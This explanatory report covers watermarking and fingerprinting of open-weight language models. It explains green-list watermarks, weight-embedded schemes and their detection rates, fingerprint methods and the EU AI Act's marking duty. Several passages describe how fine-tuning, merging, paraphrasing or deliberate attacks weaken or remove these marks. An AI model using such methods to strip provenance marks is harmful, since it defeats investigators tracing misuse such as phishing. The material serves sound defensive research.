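| Scans for exposed servers | Which models careless operators run | Servers behind a firewall |
| Requests to the developer's own hosted copy | Which kinds of misuse people attempt there | What people do with their own copies |
| Reports from victims, journalists and security firms | Details of particular cases | Cases that nobody connects with the model |

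Two tools could help with the last row. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in the text that a model writes, so an investigator who has only a phishing email can test for it. A *fingerprint* identifies a model or its ancestor, but to check it the investigator needs the model file or a service that runs the model and answers questions.

### Favouring a secret set of tokens

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the standard text watermark in 2023. It works like this:

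1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to pick a random-looking part of the vocabulary, the *green list*.
2. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token.
3. It draws the next token using the adjusted scores, then makes a new green list for the token after that.

A bonus of 2 multiplies each green token's weight in the draw by about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 50% probability, the bonus raises it to 88%. But if a token outside the list had a 99% probability, the bonus raises the green tokens' share only from 1% to 7%. The watermark is therefore weaker where the model has less choice of words. The router exploit would probably be harder to mark than a phishing email, since code leaves less choice.

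To test a text, the detector counts its green tokens and calculates a score, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives in an equivalent form:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens. If the text being tested contains 130, z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. By the usual approximation, an unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that this approximation underestimates false alarms, so the threshold needs testing on unmarked text.

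A watermark is much easier to detect in longer text. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 2.1 for 50 tokens and 9.5 for 1,000. An email provider could pool twenty short messages from one sender and find a watermark that is too faint to detect in any one of them, provided the messages aren't near-copies of each other.

According to *WaterJudge* (2024), the detector needs only the tokenizer and the function that makes the green lists, not the model, so developers whose models share a tokenizer could agree on one watermark for all of them.

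### Moving the watermark into the weights

The bonus comes from the sampling code, which runs after the model has calculated its scores. A company that hosts a model controls that code. Someone who runs llama.cpp uses llama.cpp's sampling code instead, so the thief has no watermark to remove. The university could add a watermark to its vLLM server and later test whether an essay came from that server. Its students could not switch the watermark off, but they could avoid it by writing the essay with Ollama at home.

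Researchers try to build the watermark into the weights so that it also works on such copies. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tests several methods on Llama 2 7B. One is *distillation*, which trains the model to imitate a version of itself with the green-list bonus switched on, until it favours green tokens without the bonus. Another, *GaussMark*, adds small random numbers to some of the weights and uses those numbers as the secret key. The detector calculates how the weights would have to change to make a text more likely, and checks whether that change points in the same direction as the key.

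The table shows how many watermarked texts of 200 tokens each detector caught when it was allowed to flag 5% of ordinary texts:

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to four bits (NF4) | 98% | 97% |
| Removing half of the weights (WANDA) | 100% | 97% |
| Merging in equal parts with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
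| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

Each figure is based on 100 texts and could be off by up to ten points, but the pattern is clear. Quantisation preserves the watermark because it is designed to leave the model's output unchanged, while fine-tuning on ordinary text weakens it by teaching the model ordinary word choices again. After the mathematics training, detection was worse on mathematical texts than on general ones. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer correspondence would probably lose the watermark first in its letters to customers.

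Training a model on more watermarked text makes the watermark somewhat more likely to survive later training. Gloaguen and colleagues increased the amount from 40 million tokens to 9 billion for the small model GPT-2. After 2,500 steps of later training on mathematics, the detector caught 81% of texts instead of 48%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After 2,500 steps on web text, it caught 63% instead of 47%. The researchers consider the method expensive for models of realistic size.

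### MarkTune and two methods from 2026

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts from a weak GaussMark watermark and strengthens it by reinforcement learning. The model gets a reward for writing text that the detector scores highly, while a second term in the objective keeps it good at predicting human writing. On Qwen3-4B-Base, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate rose from 78.8% with GaussMark to 96.4%. Text quality fell only slightly. *Perplexity*, which measures how hard the text is for another model to predict, was 5.04, compared with 4.92 without a watermark.

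Zhao and colleagues also report that MarkTune still had an 80.0% detection rate when the threshold allowed one false alarm in 10,000. This figure is more useful to the university because if it tested 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 100, while the stricter threshold would flag about one. But MarkTune caught only 41.4% of 50-token texts, even at the looser 1% threshold.

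*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. The altered layer contains a fixed set of green lists, and the internal state determines which of them apply. The design aims to give passages with similar meanings similar lists, which helps the watermark survive paraphrasing. The detector averages ln(p₁/p₂) over the tokens, where p₁ is a token's probability in the marked model and p₂ is its probability in the original. A token that the watermark raised from 10% to 15% gives 0.41, and one that it lowered from 10% to 8% gives −0.22.

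In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) blend the watermarked model with the unmarked original in random proportions at each training step. They then adjust the watermarked model so that even the blend produces watermarked text.

All the detection rates below are at 1% false alarms, but the models and tests differ, so only large gaps mean much:

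| | MarkTune, Qwen3 4B | OpenStamp, Llama 2 7B | Training against merges, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 96.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Quantised | 75.4% (8 bits) | 100% (8 or 4 bits) | – |
| Merged | 58.4% (with the original) | – | 47.0% (two fine-tuned copies) |
| Fine-tuned | – | 100% on news, 69.9% on answers to instructions | 33.8% after training on German |
| Paraphrased text | 85.2% (light), 25.4% (heavy) | 90.7% | – |
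| Cost in quality | Perplexity from 4.92 to 5.04 | No significant drop on three benchmarks | Perplexity from 3.81 to 5.69 |

OpenStamp has the best detection figures, but it suits only new models because the developer has to keep the original last layer secret. Anyone who had both versions of the layer could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. The marked copies of popular models that Bakshi and colleagues released can therefore serve only as demonstrations. The detection score also has no fixed error rate, because its typical value on unmarked text depends on where the text comes from. This is a serious weakness if someone's degree depends on the result. OpenStamp also weakened under longer fine-tuning on web text, though less than the methods Bakshi and colleagues compared it with.

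Merge training makes text from merged models easier to detect, but fine-tuning still weakens detection. When Scharff and colleagues merged a German and a mathematical version in equal parts, their detector caught 70.4% of German texts with merge training, compared with 21.6% with ordinary distillation. But even before the merge, fine-tuning on German alone had cut detection on English texts to about a third.

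A watermark in the weights marks a model's text even when a careless operator does nothing to add it. Someone who wants to avoid the watermark can fine-tune the model or pick an unwatermarked one.

### Fingerprints for models

Moonshot could have used a fingerprint to test whether Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi, instead of relying on a user to notice a stray identifier. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a way to add one to a model. The developer trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and if a suspect chatbot gives the same answer, it probably descends from that model. The paper reported that these fingerprints survived extensive fine-tuning.

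Two tests from January 2026 gave conflicting results on this. *KinGuard* (2026) found the method unreliable after fine-tuning, and merging quickly erased it. In *DNF* (2026), the same method still worked 100% of the time after two more rounds of fine-tuning, while a rival called HashChain fell to 0%. The two papers used different training data, and each proposes its own replacement. KinGuard's replacement still worked nearly 100% of the time when the researchers merged the marked model with a math model in four different ways. Such results are weak evidence of how well fingerprints withstand people who know one may be there. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that deliberate attacks defeated fingerprints designed to last, in one case every time and without making the model less useful.

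Other methods look for traits that a model inherits, rather than for a planted mark. An investigator who has the model's file can compare its weights with those of a suspected parent. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's internal pattern of refusal, which stayed recognisable after quantisation, fine-tuning and merging. This fingerprint is vulnerable to attacks that break the safety training, and copies without refusals are the ones a developer would most want to trace.

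If the suspect model runs on someone else's server, the investigator can only send it questions and study the answers. *Stemma* (2026) describes a benchmark for this task with 14 source models, deliberately including some that are similar but unrelated. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that telling models of the same family apart is still difficult. An investigator might therefore learn that a service runs a version of Llama but not which one.

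### The EU's duty to mark generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires some providers to put a machine-readable mark on the synthetic audio, images, video and text their systems generate, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, and older ones by 2 December 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the amending regulation, in force since 27 July, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems but kept the August date for transparency. The Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

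The duty applies to providers of AI *systems*, and a file of weights is arguably not one, because it cannot generate text until someone adds an inference server and an interface. On this reading, publishing Qwen does not by itself oblige Alibaba to mark text, but Saint-Luc may have to as the provider of its assistant. A developer that ships its weights with a chat program is closer to providing a system. An open-source licence does not remove the duty, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to systems covered by Article 50.

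Saint-Luc's assistant dates from 2025, so if the duty applies, its deadline was 2 December. The Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and lawyers could dispute whether summarising a patient's notes qualifies. If the exemption does not apply, the hospital can use the simpler kind of watermark, because it controls the sampling code on its own server. Tse and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce labelling on open-weight models in general, since operators can run a model without the marking code and remove marks from the weights.

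### What a match can establish

A watermark shows that a text probably came from a certain model or one of its descendants, but not who ran the model, because every downloaded copy has the same mark. It is also not evidence that the developer approved of the text, since anyone with the weights can produce marked text on any subject.

Giving each copy of a model its own watermark key would help trace marked text to a particular copy. Zhao and colleagues tested marked text with ten wrong keys, and each key gave a false match in 0.8% to 1.4% of cases, close to the 1% expected by chance. During a staged release such as GLM-5.3's, a developer could give each security partner a copy with its own key. If marked text then appeared where it should not, the developer would know which partner's copy to investigate. This stops working once the developer releases the same version to everyone.

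Researchers can use the same tools to estimate how much text comes from a model, without accusing anyone. Casper and colleagues want better provenance methods partly because so little is known about how open-weight models spread and what people do with them. Suppose a researcher tests a million product reviews with a detector that catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags one ordinary text in 10,000. If it flags 2,100 reviews, about 100 are false alarms, and the other 2,000 imply roughly 2,500 marked reviews, or 0.25% of the total. The true number would be higher if many people used fine-tuned copies, whose marks are fainter.

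Tracing happens after somebody has used the model. Watermarks and fingerprints don't block requests, so a thief can still get a router exploit from the model. If a developer learns from watermarked emails that fraudsters favour its model, it can only train the next release differently.
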